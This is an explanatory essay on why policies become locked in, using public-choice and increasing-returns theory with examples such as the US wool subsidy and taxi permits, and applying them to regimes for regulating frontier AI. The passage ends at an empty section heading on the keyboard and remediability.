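# Why Policies Become Locked In: Public Choice, Increasing Returns and the Case of Frontier-AI Regulation

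## What it means for a policy to be locked in

Many policies outlast the reasons governments had for adopting them. A policy is locked in when it has become so hard to abandon that it survives even where people know of a better alternative. Economists and political scientists have studied how this happens with tariffs, farm subsidies and welfare programmes. Their two main explanations are that groups that profit from a policy defend it, and that people adjust to a policy in ways that make it harder to give up. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, as governments decide whether, and how strictly, to regulate the developers of the most capable models.

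The American wool subsidy is a well-documented case of lock-in. During the Second World War and the Korean War, the United States imported half of the wool it needed for military uniforms. In 1954 Congress declared wool a strategic material and began paying farmers a percentage on top of what they earned from selling it. Wool left the Pentagon's list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued. In 1993 the National Performance Review, the Clinton administration's review of how the federal government worked, urged Congress to *End the Wool and Mohair Subsidy*. About a third of the money was then going to ranchers who raised Angora goats for mohair, a fibre that had never had strategic value, and the top 1 percent of producers were collecting almost half of the wool subsidy. Wool production had also fallen despite the payments, from 283 million pounds in 1955 to 89 million in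 1988.

In *Wool and Mohair Program* (1990), the General Accounting Office, Congress's own auditor, advised Congress to consider whether it needed the wool and mohair programme at all, and to remove the references to national security from the Act if it kept the payments. Congress renewed the payments for five years and set no objectives. In 1993 it voted to end them after the 1995 crop. Carol Canada's *Wool and Mohair Price Support* (2008) describes how payments returned for 1999 and 2000, followed by a loan programme in the farm bills of 2002 and 2008. The loan programme still exists. On the last day of 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced the rates for the 2026 crop (USDA, 2025), with mohair at $5.00 a pound, up from $4.20 in 2008.

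The obvious explanation, that sheep and goat ranchers wanted the money and lobbied for it, may well be true, but it explains less than it seems to.

### A counterfactual test

An explanation of why a policy persists has to show how adopting it changed later politics in its favour. Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence* that if farmers are well enough organised to keep a subsidy, they would presumably be well enough organised to win it if it did not exist. The subsidy would then be in force today whatever the legislature had done in the past, so the old decision does not explain why it exists now.

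Let p₁ be 1 if a government adopts a policy now and 0 if it does not, and let p₂ be 1 if the policy is in force at a later date and 0 if it is not. Under their definition, the policy persists when p₂ = 1 if and only if p₁ = 1. People tend to forget that this also requires the policy to be absent later if the government does not adopt it now.

Real cases are rarely so clean, and a looser version compares two probabilities:

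persistence = P(in force later, if adopted now) − P(in force later, if not adopted now)

Suppose a policy has a 90 percent chance of being in force in thirty years if a legislature adopts it today, and an 85 percent chance if it does not. The policy is durable but hardly persistent, because adopting it today raises that chance by only five percentage points. We can't observe both outcomes for the same policy, but we can compare referendum measures that barely passed with ones that barely failed, since they began with much the same support.

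The 1993 repeal of the wool programme gives some evidence of what would have happened without the Wool Act of 1954. Producers regained a programme within a few years. They may have had the political strength to win a subsidy even if the 1954 Act had never passed, which would make the Act irrelevant to the present programme. Or four decades of payments may have left behind flocks, organisations and expectations that would never have existed without the Act. The sequence of statutes is compatible with both explanations.

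### Four reasons a policy may last

The simplest reason a policy lasts is that it still has support, sometimes for a new purpose. After a flood struck Johnstown in 1936, Pennsylvania put a 10 percent tax on liquor to pay for recovery. Rebuilding was complete by the early 1940s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Pa. waters receded, flood tax stayed* (2013), and the revenue has gone into the state's general fund since. The legislature made the tax permanent in 1951 and had raised it to 18 percent by 1968. It brought in $361 million in 2017, according to TribLive's *New purpose sought for Johnstown Flood tax*. Legislators who raise a tax twice want the money and are not trapped by the tax. Many other states tax wine and liquor without having had a flood to pay for, so Pennsylvania might well have had a liquor tax anyway, and the flood may explain little more than the tax's name.

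Decision rules can keep a policy in force even when hardly anyone defends it. Changing a law requires agreement, often among several bodies, while keeping it usually requires none. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, cites the European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. He adds that the designers of such rules often intend to constrain their successors, and accept that they will be constrained too.

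Even plain majority voting can favour whatever already exists, an argument Coate and Morris credit to the economists Fernandez and Rodrik. Suppose a reform would bring one dollar each to 60 voters in a hundred and cost the other 40 two dollars each, and nobody can tell beforehand who belongs to which group. Each voter expects to lose twenty cents, so each votes no. If the reform had come into force anyway, the 60 would have learned who they were and voted to keep it. Whether the reform is in force later therefore depends on whether someone introduced it earlier, as the counterfactual test requires. This explanation fits wool badly, though, because the Wool Act's authority ran out at intervals and Congress had to vote to extend it.

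The most common explanation for lock-in is that organised groups defend the policy. This answers Coate and Morris's objection only if adopting the policy made those groups stronger or more motivated than they would otherwise have been. Beneficiaries may, for instance, learn from a programme who else benefits, which makes it easier to form a lobby. People may also fight harder to keep something they regard as theirs than they would have to obtain it. Coate and Morris find this second idea plausible in some cases but hard to apply, because nobody can say in general what people will come to regard as theirs.

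A policy is self-reinforcing when people respond to it in ways that give them more to lose if it ends. Once a tariff protects an industry, firms move production into it and pay for plant and training that would be worth much less without the tariff. Firms that would never have found it worthwhile to lobby for the tariff's creation may now find it worthwhile to lobby to keep it. Pierson borrows four sources of this effect from economics, including set-up costs and people's expectations about what others will do.

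### Two senses of path dependence

Many writers describe any policy with a long history as "path dependent", and Pierson complains that they seldom explain what they mean. He separates a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, which he takes from William Sewell, a process is path dependent if earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. In an example Pierson borrows from Andrew Abbott, a group has organised 40 percent of its potential members, which is a sign of collapse if the figure used to be 100 percent and of rapid growth if it used to be 10. History matters here, but nothing makes the course hard to change. An early step may even provoke a reaction in the opposite direction, as when a hated tax brings to power the party that repeals it.

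The narrow sense comes from Margaret Levi, who holds that path dependence must mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high." She compares this to a tree, where a climber can move between branches but tends to follow the one she started on.

Pierson makes this a claim about change over time. In a path-dependent process, each step along a course makes further steps along it more likely, because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of the alternatives. He calls this increasing returns. A two-thirds rule makes repeal equally hard on the day a law passes and thirty years later, whereas a tariff that draws in new factories every year becomes harder to repeal as it ages.

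From here on, "path dependence" has its narrow meaning. Persistence is broader, because a law can persist without path dependence if repealing it requires a two-thirds vote. Path dependence leads to lock-in only when the burden of switching has grown enough to outweigh the gain from a better policy.

### Two schools and their questions

Public choice is the study of politics that treats voters, officials and firms as pursuing their own interests under given rules. It grew out of a gap in mid-twentieth-century welfare economics, in which economists had worked out how markets fail but assumed that governments would correct the failures ideally. Public-choice scholars asked whether governments might fail too. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003), a founder of public choice who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, calls it a research programme rather than a discipline. When Aaron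 Steelman asked him about the title phrase in 2004, Buchanan thought it a good three-word description but an incomplete one. It captures the doubt that people in politics necessarily work for the public interest, but leaves out the argument that politics is worthwhile because it is a form of exchange. A public-choice scholar studying the wool programme looks first at who receives the payments. In the early 1990s, the top 0.3 percent of producers received an average of $98,000 each, while the half of recipients with the smallest payments averaged $44.

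Historical institutionalism explains present political institutions by the order and timing of past events. Its scholars start by asking why countries that began in similar conditions ended up with, for example, different party systems or ways of providing health care, and why those differences lasted. Pierson, who works in this tradition, warns against explaining an institution by its usefulness. He allows that an institution may exist because it serves some purpose, but it may also have begun by accident or have lost its original advantage long ago, and only studying its history can show which. For wool, that means going back to 1954 and tracing what ranchers and officials built up around the payments afterwards.

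The two approaches are compatible. Coate and Morris write as economists about a firm that lobbies for profit, and they set out to explain how a past decision shapes a later one.

### Three forms of frontier-AI regime

A frontier-AI regime is a set of binding rules on the developers of the most capable AI models. Such rules differ considerably in what they forbid, so they may also differ in how hard they would be to undo.

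A disclosure and incident-reporting law lets developers build and release models but requires them to publish certain facts and report certain harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, sets out the elements of such a law. Developers would disclose their safety and security practices and their pre-release testing, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release. Lawmakers also have to decide which developers the law covers, for instance by setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model or for its number of users. The report advises them to include, from the start, a way to change the threshold or replace the measure.

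Under a licensing regime, a developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it, much as a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. This requires an agency with examiners and standards. It also gives a licensed developer a permission that its rivals may lack.

A cap or pause on training applies before a model exists to examine. A cap forbids training runs above a set size, which lawmakers could express as a number of computing operations. A pause forbids training any new frontier model until a given date or until some condition is met.

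Both supporters and opponents of these measures have reason to care how easily a government could reverse them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and potentially irreversible harms, though they note that experts disagree about the probability. One argument for restriction is that if nobody can undo such harm but a legislature can repeal a rule, an unsure government has reason to impose the rule first and lift it later if the danger proves small. This argument works only if the legislature can and would repeal the rule.

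Opponents have reason to doubt that, and they can point to cases like the wool programme. While it is in force, a mistaken restriction holds back the benefits that Bommasani and colleagues expect from AI in medicine, agriculture and education. If a rule has the same chance, h, of being repealed each year, it lasts 1/h years on average, which is five years if h is 20 percent and fifty if h is 2 percent. If the yearly loss is constant, the total loss is ten times as large in the second case. If the rule is path dependent, h falls as the rule ages, so an estimate from its first few years will overstate the chance of later repeal.

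Supporters of restriction also have to worry about rules that are too easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 addressed the large models that many AI applications are built on, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A safeguard that ends when the government changes gives little protection against dangers more than one presidential term away.

Doing nothing may also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues, citing the early internet, argue that the first choices about a technology and its governance can create lasting path dependencies. Leaving developers unregulated is one such choice. Companies and their customers will invest on the assumption that no rules apply, and a government that decides on restrictions ten years later may find them harder to introduce than at the start.

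## Public choice: organised beneficiaries and privileges with a market price

Public-choice scholars argue that policies last because some people profit from them, so they have to explain why those people so often prevail over the larger number who lose. Most start from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) when people who share an interest will act on it together.

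### Why small groups with large stakes organise

Olson argued that people with a common interest often won't act together to pursue it. A member of a group enjoys whatever the group wins, whether or not she helped to win it, and in a large group her own help makes almost no difference. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups in which coercion or some other special device gives each member a reason to take part.

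Suppose a rule lets ten producers charge more for a product. Each producer gains $1 million a year, and 20 million consumers lose 60 cents each, or $12 million in all. If a lobbying campaign costs $500,000, any one of the producers would profit even after paying for all of it. The consumers lose more in total than the producers gain, and they could fund a campaign of the same size with 2.5 cents each. But nobody will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save 60 cents, and collecting the contributions would cost more than they raised.

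The same reasoning applies among a policy's beneficiaries. The largest wool producers had good reason to pay for a lobbyist, while the smallest could leave that to others.

Group size alone is a poor guide to who will organise, however. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argue that empirical research contradicts Olson on this point, and they explain the finding by noting that larger groups have more money and more potential contributors. A campaign costs much the same whether ten firms or a thousand stand to gain, so a large group may need only a few members who care enough to pay. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, adds that politics, technology and culture affect which groups form. Olson's argument about the stake per person is safer, since someone with a million dollars at risk will attend to a rule that almost everyone else ignores.

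### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas economists had usually explained it as protection for the public. In his account, a governing party can tax, forbid and compel, which no firm can do, but it needs votes and money to win elections. An industry supplies both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, and in return gets rules that raise its profits.

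Rival politicians gain little by opposing such a deal. People rarely vote, and they vote on whole programmes rather than single rules, so a voter has little reason to study a rule that costs her a few dollars. But the industry will work hard to elect a politician who favours it. Stigler says that nobody can hold office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil import quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

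Stigler uses the oil import quota to explain why an industry with this much influence usually doesn't ask for cash. The quota cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but a cash subsidy would have drawn in new refiners, with whom the existing ones would have had to share it. Industries therefore prefer rules that keep competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies also needed federal licences, and the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight.

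Stigler's statistical evidence is mixed. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway hauls were longer, so that trucks competed less with the railways. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for half of the variation between states. His results for occupational licences were weaker. He expected a state to license an occupation earlier if the occupation was large and concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates for eleven occupations were statistically insignificant. Both tests concern which rules states adopted and when, not how long a rule survives once its supporters have lost influence.

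Stigler stated the thesis too strongly, though he did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Fifty years later ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article. People now associate him with "regulatory capture", but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

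### Why the winners get less than they want

Stigler noticed that regulated industries rarely get everything they ask for. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8 percent. A profit-maximising cartel would have divided the quotas differently, but small firms had political strength out of proportion to their output.

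Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, made these limits central. He assumes that a regulator wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from the rule. A beneficiary supports the regulator with probability f, which rises with the gain per person, and a loser opposes him with probability h, which rises with the loss per person. The regulator chooses how many people to favour and how much to take from the rest. If he favours more people, he has more potential supporters but less to give each one. As he takes more from the losers, each extra dollar wins him less support than the one before and provokes more opposition.

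Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would hold the price at $20. A monopolist would charge $60 and make a profit of $1,600. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives producers $79 and costs customers $79.50, but raising it from $59 to $60 gives producers only $1 and costs customers $40.50. A regulator who loses votes when customers lose money will therefore stop before $60.

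Peltzman concludes that even the best-organised cartel earns less when a government runs it than it would if it ran itself. The regulator has reason to spread the gains, so some customers may get a subsidised price and some producers may lose. Peltzman expects regulation to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. A rule could then stay in force for decades while its beneficiaries change.

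Gary Becker argued in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) that waste limits what the winners can gain in a contest between pressure groups. In the example above, customers lose $750 and producers gain $700 at a price of $30, so customers lose $1.07 for every dollar producers gain. At $60, customers lose $2,400 and producers gain $1,600, or $1.50 for every dollar. As waste grows, the losers have more reason to resist and the winners have less reason to press for more. If Becker is right, a policy that grows more wasteful with age should also lose political support, which makes lock-in harder to explain.

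Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* tested Becker's theory on additions to the US endangered species list. Interest groups responded to how much they stood to gain or lose from a listing, but the results did not support the prediction that they also adjust their pressure to that of their rivals. A strong lobby may therefore not provoke opposition as readily as the theory implies.

### The agency's own interest

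The officials who administer a rule also acquire a stake in it. In Peltzman's model, the regulator wants a large majority partly because it makes his tenure more secure and earns him more deference from the legislators who control his budget. Stigler attributes some of the delay in regulatory procedures to officials' concern for their own survival.

Gordon Tullock, another leading public-choice economist, argues in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986) that officials' salaries depend on large, complex structures that a simpler policy might make unnecessary. Yet legislators turn to people inside a system for advice on reorganising it, and the academics whom agencies pay for research know who is paying them. Tullock's own explanation for why governments avoid handing out cash is that voters would reject an open payment to a well-organised group. People who want such a transfer therefore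 devise complicated procedures that hide it. Those procedures need staff, which gives officials a further reason to prefer them.

Producers usually exist before the rule and may have lobbied for it, whereas the agency's officials hold their posts because the legislature adopted it. Adopting the rule therefore creates some of its later defenders, which affects its chances of survival in the way the counterfactual test requires. The size of this effect is uncertain because Tullock gives examples rather than measurements, officials can often find other public work, and in the 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board's own chairman argued for airline deregulation.

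### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), Tullock argued that the people who make money from a policy may eventually stop earning unusual profits but still have strong reason to resist its repeal.

Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each permit brings its holder $50,000 a year more than she could earn from the same work and equipment without the limit. This extra income is a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. If investors can earn 5 percent elsewhere, the permit is worth:

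$50,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1 million

Someone who got a permit free when the limit on permits began can sell it for $1 million. The buyer collects $50,000 a year, the same as her $1 million would have earned elsewhere. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, calls this capitalisation. The asset's price already includes the value of the future rents, so the buyer earns only a normal return. The original holders made the real gain and may have retired long ago, but passengers still pay the higher fares.

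If the city now abolishes the limit, the buyer loses $1 million, although she earned only an ordinary return on her investment. She will fight repeal, and she has a better claim to sympathy than the original holder had. The city could buy back her permit, but taxpayers would have to provide the $1 million. At 5 percent, the interest would be $50,000 a year, as much as she had been collecting from passengers. The public as a whole would gain only from ending the waste that the limit had caused, such as trips that people did not take because fares were too high.

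Even when there is no permit to sell, new entrants can use up a gain just as a high purchase price can. Tullock's example is the state university in South Carolina. The first students gained because few people had degrees. More people enrolled until, by his reasoning, the marginal student did no better than by going straight to work. The state went on paying, yet closing the university would still have hurt students partway through their courses. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what a degree was worth.

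The $1 million price also assumes that buyers expect the taxi limit to last for ever. If they think there is a 5 percent chance each year that the city will end it, the price falls to $50,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05), or $500,000. The buyer then earns 10 percent a year while the limit lasts, which pays her for the risk. She has less to lose from repeal and a weaker claim to compensation, since the lower price already reflected that risk. The later fall in taxi permit prices showed that the risk was real. Buyers who are confident that a rule is permanent pay more for the privilege, so they lose more if it is repealed.

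### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

A policy can also survive without a determined lobby if people who would gain from changing it do not know that they would. In the earlier example, with 60 winners and 40 losers, the reform would have brought a net loss. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that a majority may also reject a reform that would bring a net gain. This can happen only if some of the winners already know they will win.

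Suppose a reform gives 51 of 100 voters $5 each and costs the other 49 voters $1 each, for a net gain of $206. Forty-nine of the winners know who they are and vote for it. The other 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose, so each of them expects:

(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51 = −$39 ÷ 51, or a loss of about 76 cents

They vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If a government had imposed it without a vote, all 51 winners would have discovered their gains and voted to keep it.

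Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. Authoritarian governments opened up trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, in Chile in the 1970s and in Turkey in the 1980s. Businesses opposed the reforms at first but later became their strongest defenders. The model fits this pattern, but firms may instead have defended open trade because they had by then invested in exporting.

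Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but they then learn of their losses and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing new, and Fernandez and Rodrik argue that they will keep rejecting it. Repeated votes therefore favour the status quo. This is not path dependence, because in their argument a rejection does not make later rejections more likely.

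Ciccone, in a 2004 reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, disputes that uncertainty creates a general bias against reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, workers do not know the cost of moving to the industry that reform would favour. Some vote for a reform they would have opposed had they known the full cost. Once they have paid part of that cost, they may find it worthwhile to move, in which case they vote to keep the reform. Uncertainty can therefore help to establish a reform as well as block one. Van Wijnbergen (2014) models a reform during which voters keep revising their estimates of whether they will gain, so support can change before the reform is complete.

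The argument works best for policies such as tariffs, whose removal would move many people between jobs in ways that are hard to foresee. It works less well when everyone can identify the winners and losers. Taxi owners, for example, know they would lose from open entry, and regular passengers can expect to gain.

### Why a policy exists and why it lasts

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker explain policy by the influence groups have at a given time. In Peltzman's model, a regulator facing the same groups, stakes and voting rules will choose the same policy whether the legislature first adopted it last year or fifty years ago. The policy may last for generations because the balance of power behind it lasts, but Coate and Morris object that a lobby able to keep the policy could presumably have won it even if it were not already in place.

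Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses Peltzman's later, less absolute version of Stigler's thesis, which separates the creation of a regulation from what happens afterwards. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 likewise led many smaller banks to leave the market. Even if lawmakers adopted such rules to protect patients or depositors, large firms may come to value them as barriers to competition. This could explain how a rule gains defenders who never asked for it, if they want to keep it badly enough to lobby.

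The price of a permit cannot by itself explain why the defence of a limit is stronger than the original demand for it. The buyer in Tullock's trap has put $1 million into a permit, which seems to link past and present more strongly, but a permit would have been worth as much to anyone who could expect to receive one free before the limit existed. If people weighed gains and losses equally, and knew in advance who would get the permits, the future holders should have been willing to spend as much to create the limit as later owners would spend to keep it.

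Other effects of the limit might explain why it lasts. Permit owners, unlike drivers who hope for a permit, know who their allies are, and they may fight harder for something they already have. Buyers who borrowed to pay for their permits could go bankrupt if the limit were lifted, so their banks have a reason to defend it too. These explanations are plausible, but none follows from the arithmetic of the permit's price. Public choice can explain why such a policy exists, but it is still an open question whether it also explains why the policy lasts.

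## Increasing returns: how a policy can raise the cost of leaving it

A limit on taxi permits can be harder to repeal than it was to introduce, and the price of a permit does not explain why. Historical institutionalists look for the explanation in how people adjust to a policy once it is in force. These adjustments make the alternatives less attractive. Economists worked out this process for competing technologies before political scientists applied it to laws. The simplest model of it is an urn of coloured balls.

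### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn is a large urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Every red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red, so the process is path dependent.

At any moment, the expected final share of red balls equals their present share. With three red balls and one black, for example, red's share has a 3/4 chance of rising to 4/5 on the next draw and a 1/4 chance of falling to 3/5, which averages to 3/4. Early draws change the expected final share more than late ones. Two red draws at the start raise it from 1/2 to 3/4, but if the urn already holds 51 balls of each colour, the same two draws raise it only to about 0.51 (53 red balls out of 104).

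The share of red in the urn always settles down, but nobody can predict where it will settle in a single trial. Pierson points out that it could end at 99.9 percent, 0.01 percent or anywhere in between. The urn shows how much early events can matter, but it does not show lock-in, because the probability that one colour takes over completely is zero.

For one colour to take over, the leader needs an advantage greater than its share. Let the chance of drawing a colour depend on the square of its share. If red has 3/4 of the balls, its chance on the next draw is:

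(3/4)² ÷ [(3/4)² + (1/4)²] = 9/10

Nine in ten of the new balls will be red, so red's share tends to rise above 3/4, which further raises the chance that the next new ball is red. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, relies on a theorem that the economist Brian Arthur and two colleagues proved about urns of this more general kind. If the leading colour's advantage grows without limit, one colour's share will approach 100 percent with probability one.

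### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this idea into a model of people choosing between two technologies, A and B. Users choose one at a time, in random order, and only once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, so each becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it.

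Take a user who prefers B by 6, and let each earlier adopter add 1 to a technology's value. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers who have already chosen each one, and v is what A would be worth to her with no other users, then:

value of A = v + n(A)

value of B = v + 6 + n(B)

She chooses A once n(A) − n(B) is greater than 6. From then on, even people who like B better choose A.

Suppose the other users prefer A by 6. As long as neither technology leads by more than 6, each user chooses the one they prefer, and the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. Eventually, chance gives one technology a lead of 7. After that, every user chooses the leader, so the lead can only grow. Arthur shows that this happens with probability one if the supply of users never ends. With these numbers, reaching a lead of 7 takes 49 adoptions on average. The two technologies start with equal chances,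 but if A gets ahead by 3, its chance of winning rises to 71 percent.

With the same numbers, the effect of a subsidy depends on when the government introduces it. Before anyone has chosen, a subsidy of 7 for B would win over every user, and the government could stop paying after seven adoptions. Once A leads by 20, even the users who like B value A at 14 more than B, so a subsidy of 7 would change nobody's choice. A subsidy of more than 26 would win over everyone, but if it continued it would eventually drive A out, so a government that wants both technologies to survive has little room for error.

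Lock-in is not inevitable in the model. If the gains from further adoption level off, both technologies may survive. If returns fall with use, as they do for hydroelectric power once engineers have dammed the best sites, users turn to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make lock-in worse.

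Arthur's users choose technologies separately, whereas a law usually binds everyone and a legislature can replace it with one vote. The closest equivalents to his adopters are the firms, officials and households who decide, one after another, whether to arrange their affairs around the law. Their decisions change the cost of repeal, even though they don't vote on it.

### Four sources, carried over to policies

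Arthur traced increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four also operate in institutions. Pierson extended the argument to public policies, which he thinks political scientists should study alongside constitutions and other formal institutions.

Set-up costs are the easiest to see. Imagine that a state spends $100 million on stations for testing car exhausts, which then cost $10 million a year to run. Later, engineers devise a method that costs just as much to set up but only $6 million a year to run. The state would have chosen this method if it had been available at the start. Switching now would cost another $100 million and save $4 million a year. At 5 percent interest those savings are worth $80 million, so the state does better to keep the old stations. The obstacle is the price of a second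 set of stations, not the original $100 million, which is gone either way. It lasts only until the old stations wear out, when the state has to rebuild anyway and the newer method is cheaper.

Learning makes a familiar policy cheaper to operate. Accountants, payroll clerks and inspectors spend years learning an income tax, and much of their knowledge would be useless under a different one. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the information channels and codes that organisations depend on to highly durable capital. But what people learn may not benefit the public. North observed that if institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Similarly, an adviser who has mastered a tax's exemptions earns more from a complicated tax than from a simple one.

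Coordination matters when a rule is more useful to each person because others follow it. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Once a government has prescribed a gauge, every new line increases the value of keeping it. A region that changed alone would have to move its freight from one train to another at the boundary, even if its new gauge were better.

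Adaptive expectations are beliefs about what others will do that become more likely to come true when people act on them. Under a pay-as-you-go pension, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. A worker who expects the scheme to last will save less, and by sixty she may be unable to manage without it. Politicians know this and are reluctant to end the scheme, which makes it more likely to last, as she expected. But expectations can also weaken a policy. According to *Economics and Politics*, a Cato Journal article on the origins of American Social Security, the gains and losses from starting or reforming such a scheme affect policy only to the extent that people expect them to occur. Young workers who think the scheme will collapse before they retire will save for themselves, and so have less reason to defend it.

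The four effects grow at different rates. Set-up costs raise the cost of leaving in one jump, and learning usually slows once people know a system well. Coordination effects can keep growing as long as new users join, while expectations may shift suddenly in either direction. If most of a policy's effects level off, as in Arthur's exception, it may be barely harder to repeal after thirty years than after ten.

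A policy can also change how people think about it. Political scientists call a policy's effect on its own later politics "policy feedback", and Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, divides it into two kinds. Policies give people resources and incentives, such as a payment worth defending, and they provide information and cues that shape how people understand politics. For instance, calling the wage deductions that fund a pension "contributions" may persuade workers that they have earned the pension. Pierson acknowledged that research on feedback was then mostly anecdotal. Scholars have since studied it, particularly in welfare programmes.

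### North's web of institutions

North (1990), in *The path of institutional change*, gives the Northwest Ordinance of 1787 as an example of a law with increasing returns. In it, the Continental Congress set the terms for settling a vast area of western land. The ordinance let settlers own land outright and leave it to their heirs, set up territorial governments and laid down how territories could become states. People then founded businesses and governments under these rules. The new western states, admitted under the ordinance, sent representatives to Congress who changed details of land policy to suit their own interests but kept the ordinance's basic framework.

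North thinks increasing returns are strongest where many rules and habits fit together. For example, property law is more useful where courts enforce contracts, and both work better where people expect officials to obey the law. Replacing one part may achieve little if the others stay the same. In the nineteenth century, many Latin American countries adopted constitutions modelled on that of the United States. North reports that their federal schemes failed within a few years and that country after country returned to centralised bureaucratic control. He attributes this to differences in enforcement, norms of behaviour and how people understood politics, which had developed over centuries of Spanish and Portuguese rule.

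The comparison fits his theory but is weak evidence for it. He notes that Spain had conquered settled agricultural societies in Mexico and Peru, whereas the English colonies grew up with more local political control. The two regions differed in so many ways that their later histories can't show how much of the difference came from increasing returns.

In North's account, the process can entrench bad institutions as well as good ones. Where rules reward people for taking wealth from others, organisations form that profit from doing so and use their influence to keep the rules. People also develop beliefs that excuse the results. North gives the example of theories that blamed Latin America's poor growth on its terms of trade with industrial countries. He says these theories encouraged governments to reinforce their existing institutions.

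### Why politics may strengthen the process

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in the economy, and often stronger. His first reason is that political action is usually collective. A vote for a new party may achieve nothing unless many others vote for it too, and an interest group has to spend heavily on organising before its members' contributions can support it. Once a party or group is established, people join because they expect others to.

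His evidence includes a study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol of 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (or half that, for associations open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it when she wrote. But they may have lasted simply because people still wanted what they offered. The study also leaves out associations that never became large, so it cannot show how often an early start led to a lasting position.

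Laws also bind people who dislike them. A worker with a bad employer can look for another job, but a firm that objects to a regulation usually has to move abroad to escape it. Most firms comply instead, hiring staff and buying equipment that suit the rule.

People can use political power to gain more of it. A party that narrowly wins control of a legislature can redraw electoral districts in its own favour, which makes the next election easier to win. Pierson treats this as a different source of path dependence from those Arthur and North described, because it works by imposing rules on opponents. If the imbalance grows large enough, the weaker side may stop fighting openly, and an observer could mistake its silence for consent.

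The results of a policy are also hard to judge. A firm can look at its profits, but when crime falls after a new sentencing law, people may disagree for decades about whether the law contributed. They tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe and dismiss the rest, so their beliefs become hard to change.

Pierson argues that the ways markets correct mistakes work much less well in politics. An inefficient firm may lose its customers to a better one, but government agencies rarely face competitors. Firms' results are also clearer than governments', so firms can learn from them more easily.

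Politicians' short time horizons are a further obstacle to reform. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term financing. Stockman replied that he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A reform that costs $10 billion in its first year and saves $2 billion in each later year pays for itself by the end of the sixth. After two years, though, a politician seeking re-election can show voters only a net loss of $8 billion. Even a politician willing to take that risk must get the reform past the vetoes and special majorities that protect existing law.

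Pierson mentions in a footnote that governments have one advantage over markets, which is that they can order everyone to change at the same time. His example is the British government's introduction of metric units, which he thinks buyers and sellers acting separately would have found difficult or impossible. He calls the example modest because switching costs were fairly low and the main problem was getting everyone to move together. The change was also incomplete, since British road signs still give distances in miles. But it suggests that coordination, which is so powerful in Arthur's model, holds laws in place less firmly than technologies. A legislature can solve a pure coordination problem by setting a date, though it can't so easily remove the expense of new equipment and training.

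### The keyboard and the test of remediability

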